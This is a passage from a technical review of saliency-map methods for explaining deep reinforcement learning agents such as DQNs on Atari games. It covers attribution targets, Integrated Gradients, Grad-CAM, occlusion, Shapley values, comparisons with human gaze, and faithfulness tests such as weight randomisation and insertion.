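| Screen | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action picked | Drop in Q(left) | Drop in advantage of left |
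|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 6 | left | | |
| Score hidden | 2 | 1 | left | 5 | 0 |
| Ball hidden | 5 | 6 | right | 2 | 1 |

A map of Q(left) assigns 5 to the score and 2 to the ball, although hiding the ball changes the action and hiding the score does not. A map of the advantage assigns 0 to the score and 1 to the ball.

The advantage works less well with more actions, because it compares the chosen action with the average of all of them, including very bad ones. For example, a third action could have Q(fire) = 5s − 6e, where e is a pixel of an enemy that makes firing a bad idea. With e = 1, the three Q-values are 7, 6 and −1, and the advantage of "left" is 3. Hiding the enemy raises Q(fire) to 5, which raises the average and lowers the advantage of "left" by 2, whereas hiding the ball lowers that advantage by only 1.33. The enemy therefore ranks above the ball in the advantage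 map, although hiding the enemy leaves the action unchanged.

It is better to explain the gap between the Q-values of the chosen action and the runner-up, here Q(left) − Q(right). Hiding the ball lowers this gap by 2, and hiding the score or the enemy does not change it. The gap can still miss a change of action, because hiding something can make a third action the best one without changing the gap between the original two.

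The size of a change in the gap also doesn't determine whether the action flips. A change from 1 to 0.1 doesn't flip the action, while a change from 0.05 to −0.05 does, although the first change is nine times as large. The only way to find the decision effect is to run the network on the altered screen and see which action scores highest.

### Objects in the colour of the baseline

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero to black objects, just as it does to the gap in the Breakout wall. For example, a game might have a black ball on a white background and Q = 4 × (1 − x), where x is the brightness of a pixel on the ball. With the ball present, x = 0 and Q = 4. Erasing it by painting the pixel white lowers Q to 0, so its effect is 4. Integrated Gradients gives (0 − 0) × (−4) = 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4, the correct value, with a white one.

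Averaging over several baselines is a common remedy. Averaging over black and white gives 2 here, so the ball now appears in the map, but neither replacement has an effect of 2.

A baseline that matches the intervention is better. If the baseline is the same screen with only the ball painted over, every other pixel equals its baseline value and scores zero. By completeness, the scores of the ball's pixels then add up to exactly Q(original) − Q(ball painted over), which is the ball's pixel effect, however nonlinear the network is.

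To get this match, the experimenter has to know where the ball is and what should replace it, and has to compute a new map for each object. Two forward passes already give the same total, so Integrated Gradients adds only a way to divide it among the ball's pixels. The examples with 5 and 5 show that this division can reveal little about the pixels' separate effects.

### Grad-CAM's averaged gradients

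A DQN's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel in the last convolutional layer. The network can therefore treat a feature on the left of the screen differently from the same feature on the right, but Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for all positions.

Suppose a channel has two active cells, with activations A₁ = 3 and A₂ = 1, and Q = A₁ − A₂. The derivatives are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of zero and leaves both cells blank. Setting the first cell to zero would lower Q by 3, and setting the second to zero would raise it by 1.

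Averaging the derivatives can also make Grad-CAM highlight a cell that has no effect on Q. If a channel has two cells with activations A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 4, and Q = A₁, the derivatives are 1 and 0, so the channel's weight is 0.5. Grad-CAM then gives the cells values of 0.5 and 2, highlighting the second four times as strongly as the first.

HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, gives the correct 3 and −1 in the first example and 1 and 0 in the second. Draelos and Carin prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that these values are the terms of the sum that produces the output if only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer.

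HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply to the standard DQN, which has two fully connected layers with rectified linear units between them. In this network, HiResCAM multiplies each activation by a gradient that is accurate only near the current input, and saturation can make that gradient zero for a cell that matters. HiResCAM still avoids the error Grad-CAM introduces by averaging gradients, and it needs no more computation, so there seems little reason to prefer Grad-CAM for a DQN.

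### Covered screens are unlike training screens

An occlusion can be exact as a pixel effect and still reveal little about how the agent plays. Suppose the paddle is two pixels wide, so that x₁ and x₂ are equal on every screen the game can draw, and an agent has learned

Q = 4x₁ + 4x₂ + k × (x₁ − x₂)

During training x₁ − x₂ is always zero, so k never affects the output and keeps its initial value. Two agents with k = 10 and k = −10 give the same Q-values on every screen of the game, so they play identically.

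Covering only the left pixel in black lowers Q by 4 + k, which is a drop of 14 for one agent and a rise of 6 for the other. Both are true effects on the networks' outputs, but they are measured on half a paddle, which did not appear in either network's training. Covering the whole paddle lowers Q by 8 for both agents.

In this example, the problem affects gradients and Integrated Gradients as much as occlusion. Both gradient methods give the left pixel 4 + k and the right pixel 4 − k, because a derivative, like occlusion, describes what happens when one pixel changes alone. Researchers usually raise the problem against occlusion, and Sundararajan and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust tests that alter pixels.

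*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features. For example, a faithful ranking puts the left pixel first for one of the two agents and the right pixel first for the other, so a ranking that is the same for both must either be wrong about one agent or leave the pixels tied.

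Covering whole objects with the background colour avoids the half-paddles, but the game may never draw a screen without a paddle either. Blurring has the same problem to a lesser degree. Some researchers instead use a special value to mean "unknown". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object that an agent has no reason to treat such a value as missing information unless it saw that value in training. Training an agent on partly covered screens would make them familiar, but it would produce a different agent from the one under study.

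### What the impossibility theorems prove

Each example so far concerns one invented network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a whole class of methods has the problem in general.

They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature varies a little around its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user might ask whether making a pixel brighter would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The user must choose between two candidate descriptions of this behaviour after seeing only the feature's score.

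The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which may be an average over many inputs.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that is based on Shapley values.

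The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small interval the user asks about. A black baseline satisfies this for a bright pixel but not for a pixel that is already black. Integrated Gradients always scores such a black pixel zero, however, so the user learns nothing there either. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably sized networks of rectified linear units satisfy this assumption.

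Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. Three functions of a single pixel illustrate the construction. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Score | Effect of making the pixel slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x − 0.4\| | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Output rises |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | No change |
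| 0.4 − \|x − 0.4\| | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the two outputs, so every complete method gives zero in all three cases. The model's output can change in any way between the baseline and the interval, so its change there can cancel out any change near the input. Linearity extends the same construction to one feature in a model with many.

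The main theorem follows from this. We call the user's two descriptions "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability that the user accepts "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when "falling" is true. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. For any rule based on the score, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. A coin flip already reaches that total, with 0.5 for each, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

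This result does not apply to the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond from models that hardly respond, while methods that are both complete and linear still cannot. Integrated Gradients includes distant inputs, which lets it detect effects beyond regions where the model's output is flat but also makes it unreliable about nearby inputs.

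The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity does not help a method answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

The theorem leaves several things open:

- It is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist in the class, not that training produces them.
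- It does not cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, which are not complete.
- It concerns changes too small to reach the baseline. The effect of replacing a pixel with its baseline value is a separate question, although the two networks that both score 5 and 5 show that Integrated Gradients cannot answer that one reliably either.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly address the worst-case objection. For one family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they prove that the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the true local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method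 performed close to chance.

The image result is the most relevant to saliency maps, but it is limited evidence about a DQN. The networks were classifiers, and the tests changed one pixel at a time. A single pixel rarely matters much in a photograph, but it can be a sizeable part of the ball on an 84 by 84 game screen. The choice of baseline also visibly affected Integrated Gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance which baseline is right.

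They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect a model's response to a group of ten pixels with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. At the speed Huber and colleagues measured for their DQNs, 20,000 evaluations would take about half a minute.

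### Shapley values for actions, estimates and performance

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Applied to a network, the players are the input features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known. The features join one at a time, and each gets the change in output that it causes on joining. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

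φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Shapley values are the only scores that add up to the total change, combine linearly, treat interchangeable features equally and give zero to features that never change v. These properties do not prevent the problem with redundancy. The first pixel to join gets 10 in the network where either pixel suffices, and the last pixel to join gets 10 in the network that needs both. Averaging over the two orders gives each pixel a score of 5 in both networks.

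Shapley values are useful here because using them requires defining v, and so choosing what to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show how much this choice matters in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates to try to explain its behaviour.

In one counterexample, an agent moves on a small grid where the best action is always "north", towards the goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal, so "north" has a Q-value of 8 in the two squares of the lower row and 9 in the two squares above. An observer who knows neither coordinate would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But from there the agent would go north and earn 8 whether or not it knew its coordinates.

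The reverse happens in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, the agent has to see the two marks already in that line to block it. A map of value estimates can therefore highlight something that has no effect on play and leave out something the agent needs to choose its move.

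The 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues separates three things to explain: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcomes (the reward the agent goes on to collect) and predictions (an estimate of that reward). These correspond roughly, in that order, to the decision effect, the behavioural effect and the effect on a value estimate. Outcomes are calculated for an agent that acts on partial information in the state under study and on full information in all other states.

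Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign shows "right, 10 miles", although both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second it shows "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn leads off the map. Each cell gives the Shapley values of the direction and the distance:

| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
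|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 and 0.25 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but not the reward, and it lowers the prediction because the vehicle still has further to go. A single map of "importance" would have to combine the sign's effects on the turn, the reward and the prediction.

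Direction and distance score equally because of how Beechey and colleagues handle unknown features. They average the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits that match the known features. The vehicle visits only two states, so the direction "right" can be inferred from a distance of 10 miles, and the distance gets half the credit. It would get half even if the vehicle's program never read the distance, in which case changing the distance on the sign would not affect the turn.

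Beechey and colleagues choose this rule to avoid impossible combinations such as "right, 2 miles", because they consider the agent's response to them uninterpretable. Janzing's and Covert's groups disagree over the same issue. The drawback for a causal question is that the score measures how informative a feature is about the agent's action, rather than whether the agent uses that feature. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms" and that users have to test any hypothesis they draw from them.

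Computing Shapley values exactly requires a sum over every subset of features. Ten objects have 1,024 subsets, but for the 28,224 inputs of a DQN, the number of subsets has about 8,500 digits. The largest exact example in the 2025 paper is a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to estimate the agent's output from partial information and another to predict the Shapley values for any state. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks would recover the exact values if training reached its optimum. Even the exact values would give half the credit to the unread distance on the road sign.

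## Agreement with human gaze and expert judgement

Many researchers use people to test saliency maps. Some compare the maps with the parts of the input that experts say matter, or with where players look. Others check whether the maps help people predict an agent's behaviour or notice its faults.

### Chess experts and SARFA

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA, their method for measuring effects on the chosen action relative to the alternatives, on 100 chess puzzles that each have one correct move. Three experts with Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. The agent was not a DQN but Stockfish, a chess program that searches possible continuations and rates positions with a heuristic. To score a piece, Puri and colleagues removed it from the board and ran Stockfish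 again.

Puri and colleagues summarise the agreement as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, and its AUC stayed the same after they removed a random unimportant piece from every puzzle. They also plotted curves for the formulas of Greydanus's and Iyer's groups, and both matched the experts less well.

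Taking a piece off the board changes the game itself, so all three formulas start from the real effects of removing a piece and differ only in how they turn those effects into one number. In one position, the other two formulas highlight White's queen, although it has no part in the winning tactic, because losing a queen changes the value of every move. The experts' labels show which formula best matches what chess players consider an important piece, but not whether Stockfish relies on something the experts overlooked, because the experts were explaining the correct move rather than Stockfish's search.

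In a second experiment, forty club-level players (Elo 1600 to 2000) tried to solve fifteen puzzles, either without a map or with one from one of the three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The figures in the last row are puzzling because the paper's text describes those maps as marginally better than no map. SARFA's maps clearly helped, but a map that explains the winning move also reveals part of the solution. Highlights drawn by a grandmaster who had never seen Stockfish's output might help just as much.

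### Where people look in Atari games

*Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a dataset of eye movements and actions from people playing 20 Atari games. The games advanced almost frame by frame, which gave the players time to look before they moved. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the dataset to compare people with PPO agents in six games. Since agents often reach screens that the players never saw, Guo and colleagues first trained a network to predict where a person would look on any screen. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on held-out data.

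For each game they took 100 screens from a trained agent's play and computed blur saliency maps, averaged over five agents trained from different random starting points. They then compared these maps with the predicted gaze in two ways. The first is the ordinary correlation between the two maps, which treats extra highlights and missing highlights alike. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

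KL = sum over pixels of Q × log(Q/P)

Q is the predicted gaze and P is the agent's map, each scaled to add up to 1. A pixel that people rarely look at has a Q near zero and adds almost nothing to the divergence, so the divergence is large mainly when the agent's map has low values where people look. Guo and colleagues wanted this kind of measure because people can keep track of an object without looking at it.

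The average correlation with human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. During training, this correlation also closely tracked the agents' game scores, with an average coefficient of 0.813 (0.790 for the divergence, with its sign reversed). The coefficient was only 0.404 for a control map of motion on the screen and −0.258 for a control map of eye-catching colours, edges and brightness. Training therefore seems to move the maps towards human gaze in particular, not just towards anything that moves or stands out.

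The final agreement is still modest, since a correlation of 0.320 means one map accounts for about 10% of the variance in the other. More than half of that correlation was already present in untrained networks, which have no strategy to explain. The method itself probably produces some of the agreement, because blurring empty background leaves it unchanged. Blur saliency can therefore only highlight places where the game has drawn something, and people also tend to look there.

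Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a map can agree with gaze just by highlighting the middle of the screen. They trained a network to mask the screen so that the visible part still predicts the player's next action, once for human players and once for agents of a DQN variant. They used these masks in place of saliency maps. On a scale where 1 means no better than random, the human masks scored 3.75 for agreement with predicted gaze and the agents' masks scored 3.25, averaged over six games. A fixed spot in the centre of the screen scored 2.92. In Enduro, the spot scored 5.05, higher than the human masks at 3.36.

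Guo and colleagues extended their comparison to trained DQN agents, its descendants C51 and Rainbow, A2C agents, and two kinds of agent trained by evolutionary algorithms. Agents with higher scores again tended to have more human-like maps, with an average coefficient of 0.631 over five games. The coefficient ranged from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it was not statistically significant.

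This comparison used maps with the score counter cropped out, because agents that output Q-values, such as DQNs, respond to it. Cropping is reasonable for comparing different algorithms fairly, but it removes a region where a DQN's map can differ from human gaze and still be faithful to the Q-value.

These agreement scores depend on the agent's network only through the saliency map. If someone presented the gaze-prediction network's output as an agent's saliency map, it would get a correlation of 1 in Guo and colleagues' test for any agent, even an untrained one.

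### Agents with a built-in attention layer

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, built the saliency map into the agent. Their PPO agents have an extra layer that multiplies each cell of the last convolutional layer by a learned number, and the map shows those numbers. A large number means the cell's features pass through strongly, but later layers can still ignore them, so these maps also need a test of faithfulness.

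Nikulin and colleagues compared five designs with eye-tracking data in five games. One of their metrics, the shuffled AUC, measures how well a map separates the points where people looked on a given screen from points where they looked on other screens. A map that always highlights the centre gets about 0.5, the same as guessing. The table shows this metric alongside the average game scores for two of the games. "Sparse" and "Dense" are their own designs, and the other two are adapted from earlier work. Pooling adds up the features over all positions, which discards some information about where things are.

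| Design | Seaquest score | Seaquest agreement | Breakout score | Breakout agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2,440 | 0.453 | 624 | 0.530 |
| RS-PPO | 1,670 | 0.629 | 605 | 0.654 |
| DAQN | 1,453 | 0.502 | 601 | 0.758 |
| Dense, with pooling | 1,368 | 0.693 | 532 | 0.698 |
| Sparse, with pooling | 1,150 | 0.486 | 520 | 0.612 |

Of the five designs, the one that plays Seaquest best has a map whose agreement with human gaze is slightly below chance. In Breakout, the top three designs play about equally well, but their agreement ranges from 0.530 to 0.758. The link Guo and colleagues found between score and agreement with gaze does not hold here, although scores vary a lot between runs and the designs differ in more than their maps. Nikulin and colleagues conclude that no design is clearly best and that all beat chance. The second conclusion is true on average but not in every game.

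*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a different field. It used records of where people looked to train models that answer questions about images. Shuffling the records between examples reduced agreement with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation but barely changed accuracy (55.9% against 55.8%).

### Do the maps help people understand an agent?

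A defender of saliency maps can reply that they are tools, and that a useful tool need not match human gaze. The best-known evidence for Atari agents comes from Greydanus and colleagues. They trained one Breakout agent on screens with "hint pixels" at the top that gave away the move of an expert agent. A control agent saw random values there instead. The two played almost identically. Greydanus and colleagues showed videos of both to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

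| | Control agent (correct) | Agent with hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18, and 21 of the 31 also identified the hint pixels as the information that the first agent mainly used. This is a real benefit, since most of those who chose an agent after seeing only the videos had chosen the wrong one. But the sample is small, and everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain could come from a second viewing. The students also had reason to trust these maps only because the experimenters had planted the fault and the maps happened to reveal it, and a misleading map could have changed their minds just as easily.

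Iyer and colleagues found that people could match object saliency maps to the Pac-Man scenes they came from. This tests whether a map depicts the scene, so people might also be able to match a map with random numbers on the right objects.

The largest study of an agent gave a less encouraging result. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, one saw both, and one saw neither. The agent, which estimated Q-values, played a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which quarter of the game map to attack. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions.

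Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Across all groups, the effect of reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), but the effect of saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). Saliency maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen them.

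Participants did worse at predicting the agent's next move. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and on three of them the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some participants who saw both explanations complained that they could not work out which factor mattered.

### When the explanation is wrong by a known amount

These studies cannot separate the effect of a map's correctness from the effect of its style, because nobody knew how correct the maps were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set the correctness themselves. They showed 200 people wavy curves with a heat map on top and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley. The heat map covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch,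 depending on the group, and any remaining highlight fell beside it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then were tested on 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average test accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

At 85% correctness, accuracy was 62.5%, and Baer and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real drop from 69.0%. At 70% correctness and below, people did barely better than chance, yet well over a third still felt they understood the AI.

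People who predicted well did not always identify the cause either. Among the 23 people in the fully correct group who got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, 12 described the true rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues caution that such patterns are hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they wrote.

The curves are much simpler than a game, and the experiment had no group without a heat map. It still supports part of the defenders' case, because more faithful explanations helped people predict the AI. It does not support judging faithfulness by how well people feel they understand.

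Baer and colleagues also point out that their simulated AI always used the correct rule, so any correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. Gaze and expert labels are evidence about the task, and they are evidence about the agent only to the extent that it solves the task as people do.

### Does a strong agent need what people look at?

There is a good argument that agreement with human gaze is often evidence that a saliency map shows what the agent uses. An agent that returns fast balls in Breakout across many different situations must get information about the ball from somewhere, so a map that never highlights the ball is suspect. Guo and colleagues used human gaze to sort their agents' mistakes. In some Breakout screens just before the agent lost a life, the map did not highlight the ball, which they call a failure of perception. In others, the map highlighted the ball,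 as human gaze did, but the agent still missed it, which they call a failure of policy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like just before a lost life than in ordinary play, so a human-like map does not indicate that the agent's decision was good.

Krauss and Yairi tested part of the argument by intervention. They trained DQN-type agents that received only the 16% of the encoded screen where people were most likely to look, and these agents played poorly in all six games. Other agents received the same amount of the screen, selected by the masks that predict human actions, and did about as well as agents that received the whole screen. This suggests that the information people act on is enough for an agent, but that gaze records only part of it, since people also use peripheral vision and memory. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears because the network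 that produces the mask receives the whole screen, and the mask's shape can pass on information about the hidden parts.

An agent may also benefit from information that people rarely look at. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ of their PPO agents and found the most human-like maps at γ = 0.9. In Breakout, the map of an agent with γ = 0.9999, which gives distant rewards almost full weight, centred on the number of lives left. If that map is faithful, it differs from human gaze because the agent learned to use the number of lives.

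Greydanus and colleagues found a similar case in Pong. Their A3C agent won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and barely marked the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable.

Another possible explanation for the map is that the agent follows the ball from its memory of earlier frames, since the blur covers only the current one. In a preliminary test by Greydanus and colleagues, the agent's action preferences were most sensitive to a small change in its memory just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this explanation. Comparing the map with human gaze cannot show whether the agent is tracking the ball or repeating a fixed series of moves. Moving the ball and letting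 the game run for a few steps could, because only an agent that tracks the ball would go after it.

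## Tests on the network alone: scrambled weights and pixels revealed in order

The weight-randomisation check and the insertion and deletion tests evaluate saliency maps using the network itself instead of human judgement. They don't need access to the game's internal state, so researchers can run them on thousands of screens.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight-randomisation check for image classifiers in 2018. Huber and colleagues applied it to DQNs:

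1. Compute the saliency map of the trained network for one game state.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same state again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each of these maps is to the original.

A map that reflects what the network has learned should already change a lot when the output layer is randomized, because that layer turns the network's features into Q-values.

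Huber and colleagues trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and ran the check on 1,000 states of each game. They tested patch occlusion, blur saliency, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They measured the similarity of the maps by pixel ranking, local structure and edge direction. Pairs of random maps scored between about 0.01 and 0.04, so a high score indicates similar maps. Since a scrambled network could produce the same map with the sign reversed, they also compared each new map's negative with the original and kept the higher score.

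The maps from most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights, but blur saliency maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Blacking out the circles instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the map depend much more on the output layer.

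They suggest that the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs. A short calculation supports this. Let Δh be the change that blurring causes in the last hidden layer. The output layer of a DQN is linear, so the Q-value of action a changes by wₐ · Δh, where wₐ are that action's weights. If the weights of all n actions are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected blur saliency is

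½ × n × σ² × |Δh|²

This depends on how much the hidden layer changes but not on which features change. The trained network's map probably follows the size of that change too, which would explain why the two maps look alike. With a single action, two equally large changes can have opposite effects on the Q-value, so the weights matter more.

LIME's maps changed as expected on two of the measures but stayed very similar on the one for edges. Huber and colleagues attribute this similarity to the regions into which LIME divides the screen. These regions are the same for every version of the network, and their borders show up as edges in every map.

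The check can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass easily. Failing is harder to interpret for occlusion than for other methods, because an occlusion map correctly measures pixel effects in the scrambled network too. If blurring the ball disturbs both the trained and the scrambled network, both maps should highlight it. Blur saliency's result therefore means that its scores carry little information about how the output layer chooses between actions, not that the scores are wrong.

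### A dispute about guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative gradients to zero at each rectified linear unit during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their check that the method partly reconstructs the image, much like an edge detector, and does not show what the network has learned. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, dispute this for game-playing agents. They made maps for several agents in Breakout and Seaquest, including dueling double DQNs and A3C agents, and judged the maps by eye.

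Their best evidence comes from debugging, where guided backpropagation helped them locate errors that an edge detector applied to the screen could not have located. One of their DQN variants scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so they could not tell from the score that anything was wrong. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the state-value branch, where they found two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the branches.

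This shows that the maps depend on the network to some extent, but Rosynski and colleagues list no experiment with a scrambled or untrained network. A modified Grad-CAM gave its clearest Seaquest maps for an agent that had trained for only 325 episodes and still chose 75% of its actions at random. It highlighted nothing for the same agent after 5,300 episodes. They present the early maps as a quick way to see that a network is learning, but an untrained network might have produced similar maps, since convolutional filters respond to objects on a plain background even with random weights.

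They judged the standard methods less favourably. They found plain gradients too noisy to be of much use. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer. On later layers it located objects less precisely and more often highlighted the background instead. In Seaquest it missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers. They also expected Grad-CAM to emphasise the particular fish the submarine was fleeing or chasing, but found no sign of this.

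### Revealing and removing pixels in order

An insertion test starts with every pixel on the screen replaced, for example with black. It then restores the pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them, runs the network after each step and plots the output. If the top-ranked pixels drive the output, the curve rises early, so a larger area under it is better. A deletion test starts from the real screen and covers the top-ranked pixels first. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early and the area should be small.

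The two tests can disagree completely about the same map. In one of the toy networks from the section on mathematics, Q is 10 if either of two pixels is bright, and in the other, only if both are. Here each network also has two pixels that do nothing, and the map ranks one relevant pixel first and the other last. The table shows the average Q over the four steps, with black as the replacement.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Best possible | Deletion (lower is better) | Best possible |
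|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pixel is enough | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Both pixels are needed | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |

The map gets a perfect insertion score and the worst possible deletion score for the network that needs only one pixel, and the reverse for the network that needs both. A map scores well on insertion if it ranks a set of pixels that is sufficient for the output near the top, and well on deletion if it ranks a necessary set near the top.

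### Five occlusion methods on four DQNs

Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to how occlusion maps are made. They uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step. They ran four versions of the test on each state, tracking either the Q-value or the advantage of the chosen action and filling hidden pixels with either black or random noise. They divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the unaltered screen, because Q-values in Pac-Man ranged from about 1 to about 50.

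Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of the methods' settings, such as patch size, to find ones that did well on all four versions of the test in ten varied Pac-Man states. With black patches, the combined score was 6.76 for single pixels, 2.33 for 2 by 2 patches and −0.06 for 4 by 4 patches, where 0 is average. They used the 2 by 2 patches in the main comparison because single pixels took too long.

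The results for Pac-Man, averaged over 1,000 states, show how much depends on the replacement:

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Patch occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
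| Blur saliency | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches does far better than a random map on the Q-value when the test uses black, but worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Grey patches do the opposite, probably because noise drawn evenly between black and white averages to grey. SARFA shows the same reversal for the advantage, with black circles best in the black test and blurring best in the noise test.

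The ranking also depends on whether the test measures the Q-value or the advantage. Black patch occlusion scores better than SARFA on the Q-value (3.08 to 0.83) but worse on the advantage (1.23 to 1.70). Huber and colleagues found no SARFA maps for Pac-Man that marked the score counter, which all the other methods frequently highlighted.

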